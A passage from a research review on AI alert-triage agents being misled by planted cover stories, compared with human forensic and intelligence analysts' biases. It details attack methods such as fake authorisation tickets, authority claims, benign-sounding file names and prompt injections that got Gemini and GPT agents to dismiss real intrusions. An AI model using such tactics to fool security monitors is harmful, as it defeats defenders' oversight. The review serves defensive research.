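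Pandey and Bhujang found that plain orders also failed on GPT-4o-mini, which labelled none of 120 attack records benign in response. False claims of authority succeeded on 68% of the records, but only 15% when the prompt marked the fields as untrusted data. In a typical example, a supposed security administrator stated that the entry was already on an approved list and asked for a benign label. Because these claims came with a request for a verdict, the experiment can't separate the effect of the false claim from that of the instruction.

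Canale's next attacker was a second copy of flash-lite, which wrote text for fields that a real intruder can control, such as a program's path or command line. It received only the verdict and could then try again. The texts that worked contained no instructions. Some presented the activity as a session that another team had authorised, others as routine maintenance or an automated health check, and several included a ticket number.

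| | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks with a field the intruder could write | 46 | 28 |
| Dismissed with nothing planted | 19 (41%) | 4 (14%) |
| Remaining attacks, each given a cover story | 27 | 24 |
| Dismissed at the first attempt | 22% | 17% |
| Dismissed within four attempts | 37% | 17% |
| Dismissed within eight attempts | 56% | Not tested |

The percentages in the last three rows exclude attacks that the model dismissed even without planted evidence. With those attacks included, flash-lite dismissed 34 of its 46 attacks (74%) and Gemini 4 dismissed 8 of its 28 (29%). More than half of flash-lite's 34 failures were attacks it also dismissed without planted evidence.

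The first-attempt rates are probably the best guide to an ordinary intrusion, because an intruder seldom finds out whether the defenders closed an alert. However, an intruder who knew which model the company used could practice on it beforehand. The rates are based on six attacks for flash-lite and four for Gemini 4, with 95% intervals of about 11% to 41% and 7% to 36%, respectively. These intervals are too wide to show whether the larger model is harder to fool with one story.

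It is also unclear how much of the rise to 56% is due to persuasion. Canale reports a background rate of about 10% of verdicts changing during the test of fixed strings. If each new wording had an independent 10% chance of tipping a verdict towards "benign", at least one of eight attempts would succeed 1 − 0.9⁸ = 57% of the time, whatever the words meant. A run with meaningless text of the same length would have settled this, but there wasn't one.

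Three results suggest that the content mattered. Flash-lite's first-attempt rate is twice the background rate, although the numbers are small. If rewording were enough, Gemini 4 should have given way a few more times over three further attempts, but it never did. The best evidence comes from replaying the same texts to one of the small trained models, which closed 28% of the unaltered cases, 28% of those with fixed orders, and 36–40% of those with cover stories. After further training, however, the same model showed no clear difference.

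Most attempts failed outright, with the model classifying the activity as malicious in 85% of the attempts against flash-lite and 81% of those against Gemini 4. An intruder who keeps trying therefore produces a series of alerts, and a defender could treat the series itself as evidence.

### Limiting what the model may close

Canale then added a fixed rule, outside the model, that lets the model close an alert only if its stated confidence is at least 0.9 and the alert's risk score is below 0.9. All other alerts go to an analyst.

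Without cover stories, the rule caught 6 of the 17 attacks that flash-lite had missed, but it added 4.6 false alarms a day. With cover stories, it cut the attacker's success rate within eight attempts from 56% to 30% against flash-lite, and within four attempts from 17% to 8% against Gemini 4.

The confidence condition is the weaker half of the rule because misleading evidence should make a model more confident, which helps to satisfy the condition meant to stop it. The stated confidences were also inaccurate. Their average squared error was 0.18 for Gemini 4 and 0.25 for flash-lite, the same as answering 50% every time. The small trained models stated 0.9 on every answer, so the condition had no effect on them. The risk score is a better safeguard because the software calculates it before the model reads the misleading evidence.

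The complete system relies more heavily on that score. It sends severe and rare alerts, and any alert with a risk of 0.9 or more, straight to analysts, and Gemini 4 judges only the rest. The software also passes part of each signal's weight to connected people, devices and services, so one attack tends to raise alerts in several places.

Across three separately generated simulations of the company's activity, the software detected 127 of 209 attacks. Of these, 102 reached analysts whatever the model decided. The other 25 depended on Gemini 4's decision, and all of them reached analysts too. The model also cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

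The model itself had not become much harder to mislead. It still closed 109 of the 395 alerts in which it saw part of an attack. The system did not lose those attacks, because each had another alert that the model left open or never saw. These other alerts also protected the system from cover stories. Only eight of the 25 attacks had a field the intruder could write to. In a test on seven of them, the attacker twice got Gemini 4 to close the targeted alert, but both attacks had other alerts that the attacker couldn't reach. The system lost none of the seven, though the true loss rate could still be as high as about 35%. When Canale reran the eighth attack without a cover story, Gemini 4 dismissed it anyway.

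Results were less reassuring on three more worlds that Canale generated after fixing the design. Nobody had planted a cover story in these worlds, but Gemini 4 decided 23 attacks and still got 4 of them wrong.

A bigger weakness is in the software that raises alerts before the model investigates, because an intruder needs no cover story for an attack the software misses. The software found 88% of attacks of the types its developers considered when they tuned its rules, and 17% of the other types. The attacks it missed included reading whole tables out of a database, the type most like the invented export. It caught most such cases only after Canale added a measure of how many rows each account normally reads from each table at each hour.

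### Training that rewards closing

Training rewards also affect how quickly a model settles on a harmless explanation. Canale trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on labelled alerts and then with reinforcement learning. The model received +1 for closing a false alarm and −1 for closing an alert about a real attack. Sending an alert for review earned +0.5 for a real attack and 0 for a false alarm.

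If an alert has probability *p* of being an attack, closing it is worth (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p* on average, and reviewing it is worth 0.5*p*. Closing is therefore the better choice whenever *p* is below 0.4. That threshold is far too high for a real company, because it would mean closing alerts with a one-in-three chance of being a break-in.

All six training runs made the model dismiss more attacks of types it had not seen. It closed 36% of those alerts before reinforcement learning and 43–86% afterwards. The reward is an obvious possible cause, but the evidence is mixed. Raising the penalty for closing an attack to 5 should have lowered the threshold to about 0.15, but wrong closures fell from 57% to 43% in one run and rose from 68% to 70% in another. This may be partly because the training method rescales rewards within each group of answers, which can cancel out a larger penalty.

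### One author and one simulator

Canale worked alone and wrote the attacks, the defences and the simulator. The simulated company logs every layer of its activity and can nearly always match a device to its owner, which makes it unusually easy for the software to build several alerts per attack. There are also about 49 attacks a day among 200 people. On real login records from the Los Alamos laboratory, which contained only one kind of log, the same methods found the intruders just once within 100 false alarms a day. A real triage model might well receive only one alert per attack, and those are the attacks that a cover story can hide completely.

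No human analysts judged the same alerts, so it is unclear whether an experienced analyst would allow a lower first-attempt success rate than 17–22% or about the same. An analyst could also call the team named in the story to check it.

### Verdicts that lean on names

In Canale's test, some of the stories were in the name of a program. Other work suggests that models give such names a lot of weight. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave five models operating-system logs from 51 scenarios, some with attacks and some without. The models had to triage alerts or find particular steps of an attack, such as data theft.

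The common mistake in these investigations was excessive suspicion. In the scenarios taken from a large public dataset, every model flagged all five triage attacks, but Gemini 2.5 Pro also flagged 80% of the harmless stretches of log, and GPT-5 flagged 8%. A perfect detection score means little for a model that flags as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the researchers split each log into pieces and counted an attack as found if the model flagged any piece.

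Anand and colleagues examined the 19 false alarms that at least four models shared. In 18 of them, the models' written reasons relied heavily on the names of files, scripts or tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro called a scheduled task named "clear_logs" its most damning evidence. In 17, the reasons also cited the order of events, such as which program had started which.

If an alarming name can make harmless activity look like an attack, an intruder, who chooses the names of files and tasks, might disguise an attack with a dull name such as "migrate_customers". This is an inference, because the benchmark contains no attempts to deceive the model. Dull names could even be more misleading than alarming ones, given that the code auditors questioned alarms more than assurances. The reason a model writes for its verdict also may not be the real cause. Renaming the files and running the same logs again would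 be an easy way to test both points.

Google's models erred towards suspicion here and towards dismissal in Canale's simulation. The model versions differed, but so did the inputs. Canale stressed in the prompt that innocent explanations are common and supplied facts about the people involved, while the logs here came with almost no information about the organisation. Such choices may largely determine whether a model generally leans towards "harmless" or "malicious".

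### Acting before checking

Barnes (2026), in *OpenSec*, measured the opposite error from a wrongful closure. An agent has 15 steps to deal with an intrusion that progresses while it works, from a fraudulent email to the theft of data. It can search logs and read messages, and it can also act, by isolating a machine, blocking a web domain or resetting an account. Four models each played 40 episodes:

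| Model | Episodes in which it acted | Episodes with a wrong action | Average step of first action | Actions taken after checking trusted evidence on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 | 39.2% |

Every episode contained a real attack, so acting was not a mistake in itself. The models identified the true threat whenever they acted, but they often acted against innocent machines or accounts as well. Sonnet 4.5 waited longer and made a wrong move in fewer episodes, which Barnes regards as a sign of better calibration, but it made fewer wrong moves mainly because it acted less often. Among the episodes in which each model acted, the share with a wrong action was 72% for Sonnet 4.5, 70% for DeepSeek 3.2, 77% for Gemini 3 and 82.5%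 for GPT-5.2.

These figures can't isolate the effect of misleading evidence, because no scenario has a version without prompt injections. Barnes counted the actions whose target appeared only in injected text. Injections written to suit the situation produced such actions at rates of 15–25%, and cruder ones at 7% or less. Wrong actions were much more common than that, so obeying injections probably explains only a minority of them. The rest could come from misleading records, carelessness, or a prompt that listed every available countermeasure.

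The low rate of checking is another form of premature closure, but here it leads to a needless shutdown instead of a closed alert. An intruder might also exploit this by planting records that make an essential server look compromised.

### False causes for faults

In a 2026 USENIX Security paper, Pasquini and colleagues report the highest success rate, with planted text that succeeded against IT repair agents in 90% of 180 trials. They also tried ten standard prompt injections in the setting where the main attack worked best, and none succeeded. The agent recognised the injected text as malicious in just over half of those trials.

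The text contained both evidence (the false diagnosis) and advice (the harmful repair). A trial counted as a success only if the agent proposed the attacker's repair, so the 90% success rate measures how often agents followed the advice. The share that believed the false diagnosis but did not propose the repair is unknown.

The conditions also favoured the attacker. The systems had no real fault, and the attacker's own requests produced the errors, so the attack was the only real cause for the agent to find. The models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, are old, and the attack succeeded less often against the newer GPT-4.1 (84%, compared with 96% for GPT-4o).

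Agents often added true facts to the false diagnosis. For example, they included the exact version of the web server, which they had looked up themselves and which was not in the planted text. Such accurate local details might make a manager reading the report trust the explanation more. Similarly, an agent that accepted the cover story in the migration ticket could add the database's real size and the server's real name to its summary.

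Pasquini and colleagues blocked every attack by replacing the text that outsiders can write with neutral labels before the agent reads the logs. A username containing a false diagnosis becomes something like "User#12". The agent loses little useful information when its task is to repair a fault, because the words a visitor typed rarely explain why a server failed. In a security investigation, those words may be the evidence. A triage agent that saw only "Script#7" and "Ticket#3" could not be misled by the cover story, but it also could not recognise a real migration.

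## Studies of human examiners and analysts

Canale's simulation has no human baseline for its triage models. The closest substitutes are experiments on fingerprint examiners, digital forensics examiners and military intelligence analysts. Misleading information affects these professionals too, but the size of the effect varies widely between experiments.

### Fingerprints judged under a false story

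In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an innocent man in Oregon. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, used that mistake as a cover story. They recruited five examiners with an average of 17 years' experience and found a pair of prints that each had declared a match in 2000. Two other experienced examiners, who knew nothing about the cases, confirmed that all five pairs matched. A colleague then gave each examiner their old pair and said it was the FBI's mistaken match. The examiners had agreed to be tested at some point in the next year, but did not know that this was the test.

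Only one of the five called the prints a match again. Three now said the prints definitely did not match, and one said there was too little information to decide. The colleague had instructed them to ignore the background and judge only the prints.

Five people is a very small sample, and nobody re-examined an old pair without being told the false story, so some of the changes might have happened anyway. *The forensic confirmation bias* (Kassin, Dror and Kukucka, 2013) cites a finding that examiners who see the same prints twice reach a different conclusion about 10% of the time. At that rate, the chance of four or more changes among five examiners is about 1 in 2,200. Even if the rate were 30%, the chance would be only about 3%. The story therefore probably did change the verdicts, but the experiment gives little indication of how often a less dramatic story would.

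Whether the examiners were unreasonable is less clear. Someone who hears that a pair of prints is a famous mistake has good reason to expect a mismatch, and Bayes' rule would also favour one. But the examiner reports a conclusion about the prints alone, so an investigator who then treats that conclusion as support for the story counts the story twice. An agent makes the same error when it treats three notes by one author as independent. Kassin and colleagues borrow the term "investigative echo chamber" for this double counting.

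Ordinary case information had a much weaker effect than the Madrid story. In Dror and Charlton (2006), *Why Experts Make Errors*, six examiners each judged eight pairs that they had judged before. Some pairs came with a note that the suspect had confessed, which suggests a match, or had been in custody at the time of the crime, which suggests a non-match. The examiners changed 6 of 48 decisions (12.5%), hardly more than the 10% one might expect without any notes, and two examiners changed none. Changes were most common for difficult prints and where the examiner had extra information, so the notes may have had some effect.

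### Ambiguous evidence and fixed procedures

Kassin and colleagues use the term "forensic confirmation bias" for the effects of beliefs, motives and context on how people collect, perceive and interpret evidence in a criminal case. They conclude that ambiguous evidence is the most vulnerable to this bias. In one experiment they review, ten polygraph examiners from the Israeli police scored charts that independent raters had found inconclusive. The examiners were more likely to score a chart as deceptive if they had heard that the person later confessed, and as truthful if they had heard that someone else had confessed. The same information did not affect how they scored charts that clearly indicated deception or truthfulness.

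The database export is ambiguous too, and an intruder who can choose the method of attack can try to keep it that way.

DNA analysis of mixed samples also leaves room for judgment. Analysts in a gang rape case knew that prosecutors needed evidence to support a cooperating suspect's account, and they concluded that the sample implicated the men he had named. When Dror and Hampikian gave the same sample to 17 other analysts without that background, 12 excluded one of those men, four found the sample inconclusive, and one agreed with the original result. The comparison wasn't controlled, because the 17 analysts may have worked to different standards from the original ones.

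Two Dutch experiments found no such bias. Twelve shoe-print examiners gave the same evaluations whether or not the case description suggested a match. Six firearms examiners judged six pairs of bullets twice, once with a suggestive description and once without. They changed 10 of their 36 judgments, but the changes did not lean significantly toward the conclusion the description suggested. Without a comparison group, researchers might easily have attributed all ten changes to the description.

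The Dutch researchers suggest that fixed procedures protected the examiners, such as the shoe-print protocol, in which the examiner scores each feature and adds up the scores. Kassin and colleagues point out that the descriptions may have been too weak to create an expectation. Either way, alert triage would be hard to reduce to such a protocol, because an examiner can compare two shoe prints without knowing who confessed, but an analyst needs the context to triage an alert.

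### The same disk, different findings

Digital forensics is much closer to alert triage. According to Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias*, Sunde and Dror (2021) gave 53 examiners from eight countries the same evidence file from an office computer and asked them to investigate a leak of confidential information. One group received no background information. The others received information that pointed strongly to guilt (the suspect had confessed), weakly to guilt (the suspect had sided with the workers in a wage dispute) or to innocence.

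The researchers tracked 11 traces in the file, such as emails, documents and chat messages. None was complex, but nobody found all 11. About two thirds of the examiners found between five and eight, and about a quarter found four or fewer. The group whose background suggested innocence found the fewest. The group told about the wage dispute found significantly more. The group that knew of a confession found about as many as the group with no background, perhaps because a confession makes a thorough search seem less necessary.

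This is the most useful human result for the database export, because examiners who expected something harmless found less evidence. A believable ticket might lead an analyst to look at fewer records. However, the examiners got this background directly from the researchers, not from something a suspect had planted on the disk. The traces were also real, so the suspicious examiners who found more of them did better work, even if bias was the reason.

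Examiners with identical information also disagreed with each other. On the measure of agreement that Sunde and Dror used, 0.80 or more is strong and below 0.667 is inadequate. The highest scores were 0.51, for the group that knew of a confession, and 0.44, for the group whose background information suggested innocence. The result of comparing a model with a single analyst would therefore depend heavily on which analyst the researchers chose. According to The Justice Gap, Sunde and Dror warn that people often see digital evidence as "objective and credible" even though producing it involves many judgments.

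Job titles and years of service may not show which examiners are more accurate. Forensic Resources summarises a test of digital forensics examiners that recorded their education, work experience and type of laboratory. Accuracy varied widely, and completing a certification programme was the only factor associated with higher scores.

### How intelligence analysts treat contradictory reports

*Expert decision-making in evolving situations* (Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner, 1989) studied how US Army intelligence analysts change their minds. Working in pairs, the analysts read a battlefield scenario, chose which of three routes the enemy was most likely to attack by, and said how confident they were. They then received three rounds of 15 reports each. In each round, three reports supported one of the two most likely routes, three supported the other, and nine were neutral.

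The reports therefore favoured neither of the two main routes, yet the analysts were generally confident in their original choice and tended to become more so. Some of that increase could be reasonable. An analyst who gives the three routes probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% should raise the first to 62.5% if the reports rule out the third without favouring either of the others. The analysts' ratings of individual reports are better evidence of bias. They usually recognised that a report contradicted their view, but gave it less weight than a supporting one, often treated it as neutral and sometimes dismissed it as deliberate deception.

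Heuer warned of this habit in analysts who suspect deception. In the database case, an analyst who expects forgeries could decide that the badge log is forged rather than the ticket.

In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004), Cheikes, Brown and colleagues ran a similar test with 24 employees of a research company, 12 of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. The case was the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. Participants considered three causes: a crewman rammed the powder bags in too hard, static electricity ignited the powder, or a gun captain planted a device. They read 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds and divided 100 points among the causes after each round. They also rated how strongly each piece supported or contradicted each cause, from −2 to +2.

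The researchers arranged the evidence so that the first two rounds favoured the ramming and the planted device, while the complete set, in their judgement, favoured static electricity. Half the participants used a version of analysis of competing hypotheses, and the other half simply read the evidence. Those who simply read it still gave ramming the most points at the end, an average of 42.8, compared with 28.5 for static electricity. The true cause has never been established, so it is not known whether this ranking was wrong.

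Participants took a piece of evidence to point the opposite way from what the researchers intended in only 14 of 984 ratings. But the more confident they were in a cause, the more weight they gave to new evidence in its favour. The correlation between confidence and the next round's ratings was 0.23 for participants with analytic experience and 0.47 for those without.

Cheikes and colleagues interpret this correlation as bias, but differences in background knowledge could also explain it. An engineer who knows how easily static ignites powder might reasonably favour static from the start and rate later evidence for it more highly. Randomly assigning participants' first impressions would have ruled this out.

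The failed agent runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues analysed showed a partly similar pattern, although those agents more often failed to mention contrary evidence. Participants in the Iowa study had to rate every item, so they had less chance to overlook one. An analyst with a queue of alerts could well do worse.

Experience seems to help somewhat. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, tested 71 analysts who assess risks such as floods and terrorism for a European government, along with 118 master's students. The analysts showed less confirmation bias than the students, even on questions outside their field. Still, in every condition, including after 40 minutes of training, analysts gave the biased answer to at least 35% of the questions and students to at least 45%. Bias fell in both groups after the training,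 but because everyone took it, some of the improvement could have come from answering similar questions twice.

Both groups also considered themselves less biased than the average person, and those judgments were unrelated to how biased their answers were. An analyst's claim to have kept an open mind is therefore poor evidence that they examined the ticket fairly. The bias is not strong in every experiment, however, and in some of them most analysts weigh the evidence on both sides.

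### A forged clue in Olympic Destroyer

Unlike those experiments, the Olympic Destroyer attack involved an opponent who forged evidence for specialists to find. The malware disrupted computer systems during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in South Korea in February 2018. In the following weeks, security researchers linked it variously to North Korea, China and Russia.

One clue pointed firmly to Lazarus, a group associated with North Korea. Microsoft's programming tools leave a block of data called the Rich header in the programs they build, recording the versions of the tools used. The header in one of the malware's components was identical to the header in an earlier Lazarus program. Because the header seemed to have been left by accident, it was more convincing than an open claim of responsibility would have been.

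Researchers at the security company Kaspersky exposed the forgery by comparing the header with the rest of the program. The header described old tools, but the code contained a reference that only newer tools would have produced. The researchers concluded that somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus program. In 2020 the United States charged officers of Russian military intelligence with the attack.

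The forged header was misleading deception, but the conflicting clues together left the research community as a whole uncertain. The Kaspersky researchers detected the forgery because the header, which the attacker could copy at will, contradicted code that the attacker could not easily make consistent with it. The server inventory could expose the migration ticket in the same way. But the Kaspersky researchers were specialists with weeks to work on a famous case, so their success is weak evidence of what an analyst would catch in a few minutes.

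### Time per alert and the errors nobody counts

According to TechInformed's report on Google's triage agent, a manual review takes 30 minutes. At that pace, reviewing 10,000 alerts a day would take 5,000 hours, or 625 people working eight-hour shifts. A large organisation with tens of thousands of alerts must therefore give most of them only a quick glance or no review. Comparing a model with a careful analyst who has half an hour overstates how well people would handle many of these alerts in practice.

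Wrongful closures by human analysts, like successful forgeries, are hard to count because a company's known cases leave out any theft that nobody noticed.

Sunde and Dror recommend slipping invented cases into examiners' normal work without telling them, which would avoid this problem. A security team could do this with staged exports, some accompanied by a forged ticket. It would also need to stage legitimate migrations for comparison.

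### People who review a model's verdict

Many companies would have a person check the model's decisions, but this only helps if the person does more than approve them. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. People may miss a problem because the aid did not report it, or follow the aid's advice even though other information shows that the advice is wrong.

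A reviewer who sees only escalated alerts can't catch attacks that the model wrongly dismissed. Reviewing every verdict can catch them, but the benefit shrinks quickly if the reviewer approves closures without checking. In a hypothetical example, cover stories lead the model to close 20 out of 100 attack alerts. A reviewer who investigates every closure properly and catches 80% of the errors would miss four attacks. A reviewer who approves half of the closures without checking and investigates the rest equally well would miss 12.

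The company could miss even more attacks, because the reviewer reads the same ticket as the model. If the alerts that mislead the model are also the most likely to mislead a person, the reviewer might catch only half of the errors among the investigated closures. The company would then miss 15 attacks.

Mayfield's case shows that repeated checking can fail to catch an error. Several FBI examiners and an examiner working with the defence confirmed the match. They had all compared the print with a suspect whom somebody else had already selected. The mistake was discovered only when the Spanish authorities matched the print to another man. Kassin and colleagues also list computer-generated rankings of suspects among the influences on examiners. A verdict of "benign, 95% confidence" at the top of an alert could influence a reviewer in much the same way.

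### Models and people on comparable tasks

Anchoring allows the most direct comparison between people and models, because researchers have given both much the same test. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 were less susceptible than people usually are, while the small model Qwen3-8B was far more susceptible. Models are therefore not generally worse than people on this test. However, the anchor in the test is a random number, which is very different from a ticket that explains the evidence, so the result may not carry over to such tickets.

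Wan and colleagues came closer to studying planted evidence when they showed documents they had fabricated to both models and human experts. But the two groups answered different questions, so their scores can't be compared to determine which group was more gullible.

Diagnosis is a weaker basis for comparing models with humans. Doctors and models both commit to a diagnosis too early, but a model's rate of doing so on exam questions with the right answer removed can't be compared with doctors' error rates in clinics, because the cases and the opportunities to gather more information differ.

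To compare security analysts with models, researchers would need to give both groups the same alerts, records and search tools, and test them with and without the cover story. They would need to measure how much the story changes each group's verdicts, since either group may tend to close or escalate alerts regardless of the story. They would also need larger samples than most of the experiments on professionals used. Reliably distinguishing a 20% rate of wrong dismissals from a 40% rate would take roughly 80 independent judgments from each group.

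### Three meanings of "faster"

Whether models settle on a harmless explanation faster than people depends on whether "faster" means taking less time, gathering less evidence, or considering fewer alternatives. For example, an agent that runs 40 searches in a minute takes less time than an analyst who runs ten in half an hour, but gathers more evidence.

| Meaning | Evidence about models | Evidence about people |
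|---|---|---|
| Less time | Google's agent averages 60 seconds per alert | Manual review takes about 30 minutes |
| Less evidence gathered | In *DRNOISE*, a false summary cut GPT-5.4's searches from 7.1 to 4.5 | Sunde and Dror's examiners found the fewest traces when the background suggested innocence |
| Fewer alternatives considered | In *CLIMB*, GPT-5.6 often missed a second, equally severe condition | People who named a suspect early then looked for evidence against that suspect |

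Only the first row supports a comparison between models and people, and in it the model is clearly faster. That speed is harmless if the agent has checked what matters. The other two rows show that models and people can both stop checking too early, but the tasks differ too much to tell which stops sooner.

In an experiment that Kassin and colleagues describe, participants read a mock police file containing weak evidence against a possible suspect, and the researchers asked some of them to state an early theory about who did it. Those participants then searched for and interpreted evidence in ways that fitted their theory. The experiment suggests that counting the explanations an investigator lists at the end is not enough, because someone can list theft as a possibility without having looked for evidence of it. A better measure would combine the list with the search history and record whether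 the analyst or agent ran at least one query whose result could have ruled out the migration.

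## Trials of reasoning models and longer reasoning

Experiments on whether reasoning protects a model from being misled seem to disagree, partly because they make three different comparisons:

| Comparison | What else could explain a difference |
|---|---|
| A reasoning model against a standard one | The two models usually had different training |
| The same model with a larger reasoning budget | The model may ignore the budget, or react to being told to think harder |
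| Longer answers against shorter ones | An answer may be long because the model was already in trouble |

Comparing answers by length can't show that reasoning causes errors, because harder questions draw longer answers. Even when researchers rank several answers to the same question by length, the model still determines how long each one is. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes one hypothesis, that longer answers do worse because early errors lengthen them: the model writes a short answer when it starts on the right path, and a long one when it starts with flawed reasoning and struggles to recover.

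### Less anchoring in price negotiations

The best-known evidence for protection comes from Takenami and colleagues, who had models bargain over 161 items from online classified adverts. In one condition they told the seller to open with a price above its target, and in another they also told the buyer about this tactic. They scored the buyer's result as

(highest acceptable price − agreed price) / (highest acceptable price − target price)

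so a buyer who pays the target price scores 1. The table shows how far the high opening price lowered the buyer's score:

| Buyer | Not told of the tactic | Told of the tactic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1, a reasoning model | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5 | 0.26 | 0.00 |

QwQ was less anchored than Qwen2.5 in both conditions. But without the warning, o1 was no less anchored than GPT-4o, so the general conclusion that reasoning models resist anchors is based on one pair of models. The extra training that produced QwQ may also have changed how it bargains in other ways. Both reasoning models got better prices than their counterparts even when the seller used no anchor.

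The warning halved the effect on o1 but barely reduced it on GPT-4o. Reasoning may therefore help more when the model is warned what to look out for. But unlike a buyer, who always knows that an offer comes from the other side, an agent can't be sure whether an opponent wrote the ticket it is reading.

Other evidence that reasoning protects models comes from tests of whether they can work out what people believe. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), a Claude model did significantly better in one experiment with reasoning switched on.

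### No clear benefit in management decisions

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested seven models on 30 short management scenarios, five for each of six biases. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in a detail that should not affect the answer, such as a number that could act as an anchor. The models answered on a numbered scale, and the bias score was the shift in the answer between versions divided by the scale's length.

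Kraishan tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched on and off, so differences in training can't explain any difference in bias within those models. For DeepSeek and Qwen, Kraishan compared the reasoning model with a separate standard model. The reasoning version was slightly more biased in all four families, by 0.031 on average. The 95% interval runs from −0.010 to 0.074, which includes zero, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning either reduces or increases bias.

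That average covers all six biases, and the results for anchoring alone are less clear. Anchoring was weakest in Qwen3's reasoning model (0.11) and strongest in Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning (0.20), but five scenarios are too few to conclude much.

Higher token limits didn't reliably reduce bias either, although most of the models never used the extra tokens. Kraishan requested limits of up to 8,192 tokens. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens whatever the limit, and the DeepSeek and Qwen reasoning models often exceeded the lowest limit. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote more as the limit rose, and it averaged only 620 tokens at the highest setting. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about very long reasoning.

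Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering lowered anchoring in all five scenarios, while no increase in budget lowered it in all five. But the average reduction was only 0.015, about a tenth of the anchoring effect, and was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

### DeepSeek R1's fall from 70% to 30%

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models trivial counting questions, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange. They added as many as five irrelevant statements to each question, many of them about probabilities. With five such statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest.

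This widely cited decline comes from ranking answers by length. R1 did not show it when the researchers set the reasoning budget themselves. OpenAI's o3 held steady as its budget rose and declined only slightly in its longer answers, perhaps partly because its reasoning was shorter throughout.

The results for Claude Opus 4 are better evidence that extra reasoning can do harm. Its accuracy dropped from nearly 100% to about 85–90%, both when its answers were longer and when it had a larger reasoning budget. The instructions may have contributed to the drop, because the researchers raised the budget partly with phrases such as "think harder", which could suggest that an easy question is difficult. The effect also depends on the model. When the distractors were pieces of computer code, a larger budget made o3 more accurate and Opus 4 less accurate.

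In their reasoning, the models tended to try to use everything in the prompt. An agent with that habit might look for a role for every record around the database export, and the migration ticket would provide one.

### Results from 2026

These were all 2025 models, and tests published in 2026 have looked at similar questions with different tasks. Lee and colleagues also ranked answers by length when they found lower accuracy in longer answers.

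Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, compared types of model instead, using 60 graduate economics problems with and without an irrelevant passage:

| Type of model | Number of models | Without the passage | With the passage | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default | 17 | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 |
| Can reason, but not by default | 16 | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 |
| No reasoning mode | 5 | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 |

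The differences in loss were not statistically significant, and Akimitsu concludes that reasoning gives no protection. However, the models that reason by default lost 17% of their original scores, while those with no reasoning mode lost 31%. The result therefore depends on how loss is measured, and the stronger models may have lost a smaller share because of something other than reasoning. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points with or without the passage, so it didn't reduce the loss the passage caused.

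The passage made answers slightly less consistent across five repeated runs for models that reason by default, and slightly more consistent for models with no reasoning mode. These changes were only one or two points on a 100-point scale, probably too small for a defender to catch a misled agent by running each alert several times. Repetition also doesn't help when a model always gives the same verdict. When Canale reran flash-lite's triage, all 169 verdicts were identical.

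### Noticing a false statistic and relying on it anyway

Unlike an irrelevant passage, the misleading evidence in *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) argued for a false conclusion and looked credible. Models read a workplace chat in which four sources estimated a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One analyst disagreed with the other three and described a sound method but reported an impossible statistic. In one version, the analyst claimed a 95% confidence interval of 74.97–75.03% from 2,400 accounts. A sample of that size would give roughly 73.3–76.7%, so a careful reader could detect the problem from the message alone.

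When asked to review that message by itself, all six models tested identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. In the chat, the researchers measured the analyst's influence as

(model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's estimate − average of the other sources)

A score of 0 means the model followed the other sources, and 1 means it adopted the analyst's figure. Four of the models could run with reasoning on or off. In both modes, impossible statistics influenced them almost as much as valid ones, with a difference of at most 0.03, though another of the paper's tables implies 0.08 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Reasoning rightly made Qwen3-32B give less weight to a claim with no method behind it, but it didn't help any of the four discount an impossible figure.

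The written reasoning shows one way this can happen. On the customer question, three Claude models questioned the statistic in 15–29% of cases, but still endorsed the analyst in 48–77% of those cases. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, called the interval "extraordinarily narrow" but then described the same analyst's figure as "the most methodologically rigorous".

A specific instruction had a larger effect than reasoning alone. When Opus 4.5 was told to verify that each source's statistics were consistent, the influence of impossible statistics fell by 0.24 and that of valid ones by only 0.05. The other five models reduced both by similar amounts, so they were more suspicious of all statistics rather than checking them. In triage, this would keep genuine migrations open along with forged ones.

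### Checking a story or elaborating it

These results could be mixed because reasoning can have two opposite effects. It protects a model that checks a claim against evidence the claim's author did not control, but it makes matters worse when the model invents reasons why everything else fits the claim.

Longer reasoning should help a model catch misleading evidence when the model has an independent record and checks the evidence against it. In the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, earlier mistakes did not affect reasoning models, which always had access to the list they needed. If there is no such record, the model should be more likely to elaborate on the misleading evidence. GPT-5, also a reasoning model, came to accept MisBelief's hardest claims when it had only the fabricated evidence.

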